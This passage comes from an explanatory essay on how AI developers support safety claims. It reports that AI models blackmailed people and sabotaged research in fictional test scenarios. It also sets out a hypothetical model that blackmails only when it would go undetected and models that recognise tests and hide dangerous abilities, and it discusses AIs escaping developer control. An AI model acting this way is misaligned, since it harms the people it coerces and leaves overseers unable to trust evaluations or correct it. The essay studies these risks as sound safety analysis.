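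The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the team left out this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

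So values can carry over to situations unlike those in training, at least sometimes. But the same experiments show that this can depend on details that an ODD for an office assistant would be unlikely to list, such as the assistant's name. In a version of the research-sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had another name. The team suspects that, under a different name, the model drew less on its safety training and more on fiction in its training data.

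Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods transferred poorly and others well, but it suggests that the better methods have not solved the problem in general.

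Chen, Wen and Kirchner's results are somewhat more encouraging. Their agents' best methods still worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, they chose failures that researchers already know how to measure, and a disposition claim also has to cover failures nobody has noticed yet.

### Why good behaviour in tests isn't enough

Two models can pass the same test for different reasons. *Teaching Claude why*, a post from Anthropic, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in the test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas much like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 and the later Opus 4.5 both scored near zero for blackmail, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, a difference the blackmail score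 could not have revealed.

In that case, broader tests did reveal the difference, but there are some differences that no ordinary test can reveal. Suppose model A never blackmails anyone, and model B does so only when it would succeed and nobody would find out. Testers watch every run, so neither model blackmails anyone in a test. If an assessor thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance of having model B, that estimate should still be 5% after a million clean tests, because both models were certain to pass.

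In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could actually succeed in acting against its developers "dangerous inputs". A disposition claim matters most in those situations, but a responsible tester can't create them. A taxi company can test its self-driving cars in snow with a safety driver on board, but a developer can't test a model by giving it real chances to escape control. A staged chance can substitute for a real one only if the model believes it, and recent models often recognise tests.

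The claim therefore rests on the assumption that training produced the intended values and not others that lead to the same behaviour in tests. Evidence for that has to come from something other than behaviour. One possible source is the training data, which can be filtered to remove examples of bad behaviour, but Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found at Google DeepMind that filtering often works surprisingly badly. They studied training on example responses written by another model, called the teacher. For blackmail in the fictional dilemma, whatever carried the trait was hard to spot in the text, and there were small sets of prompts where using a different teacher's responses removed the behaviour but deleting the prompts did not.

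Developers can also look for evidence in the model itself. They can read its written reasoning, but Lindsey warns that this is becoming less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey's team wants to inspect models' internal activity directly, which could in principle distinguish model A from model B. Nobody has yet shown that this works reliably enough to support a certificate.

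Developers don't rest their safety claims on a model's disposition alone. OpenAI holds that, given the current state of research, alignment can't be the only protection during training. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's audits can't rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action in some situations. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub considers most current models quite well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

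### How the claims compare and combine

| Basis of the claim | What is bounded | Who checks it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain of use | The conditions of operation | An approval authority in Europe; mostly the maker in the United States | An undetected exit, or a condition that nobody listed |
| Capability | The harm the model is able to do | The developer, with assessors it invites | A better model, better tools or more attempts |
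| Process | How the developer works | The developer, invited assessors and, for legal duties, the European Commission | A hazard that a well-run company misses |
| Human baseline | Errors compared with a person's | Vehicle regulators for driving; nobody for general models | No agreed person or task, or one mistake repeated everywhere |
| Disposition | What the model would choose to do | The developer, with assessors it invites | A situation in which the trained values don't hold |

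A developer can combine several of these claims, and OpenAI describes its approach as defence in depth, in which one layer should limit the harm when another fails. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose the evidence about a model's capability and the evidence about its disposition each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the two errors are independent, the chance of both is 1%. But a model that recognises tests could hide a dangerous ability and behave well in the same evaluation. If there is a 5% chance of that, the chance that both kinds of evidence are wrong is at least 5%, which is at least five times the figure for independent errors.
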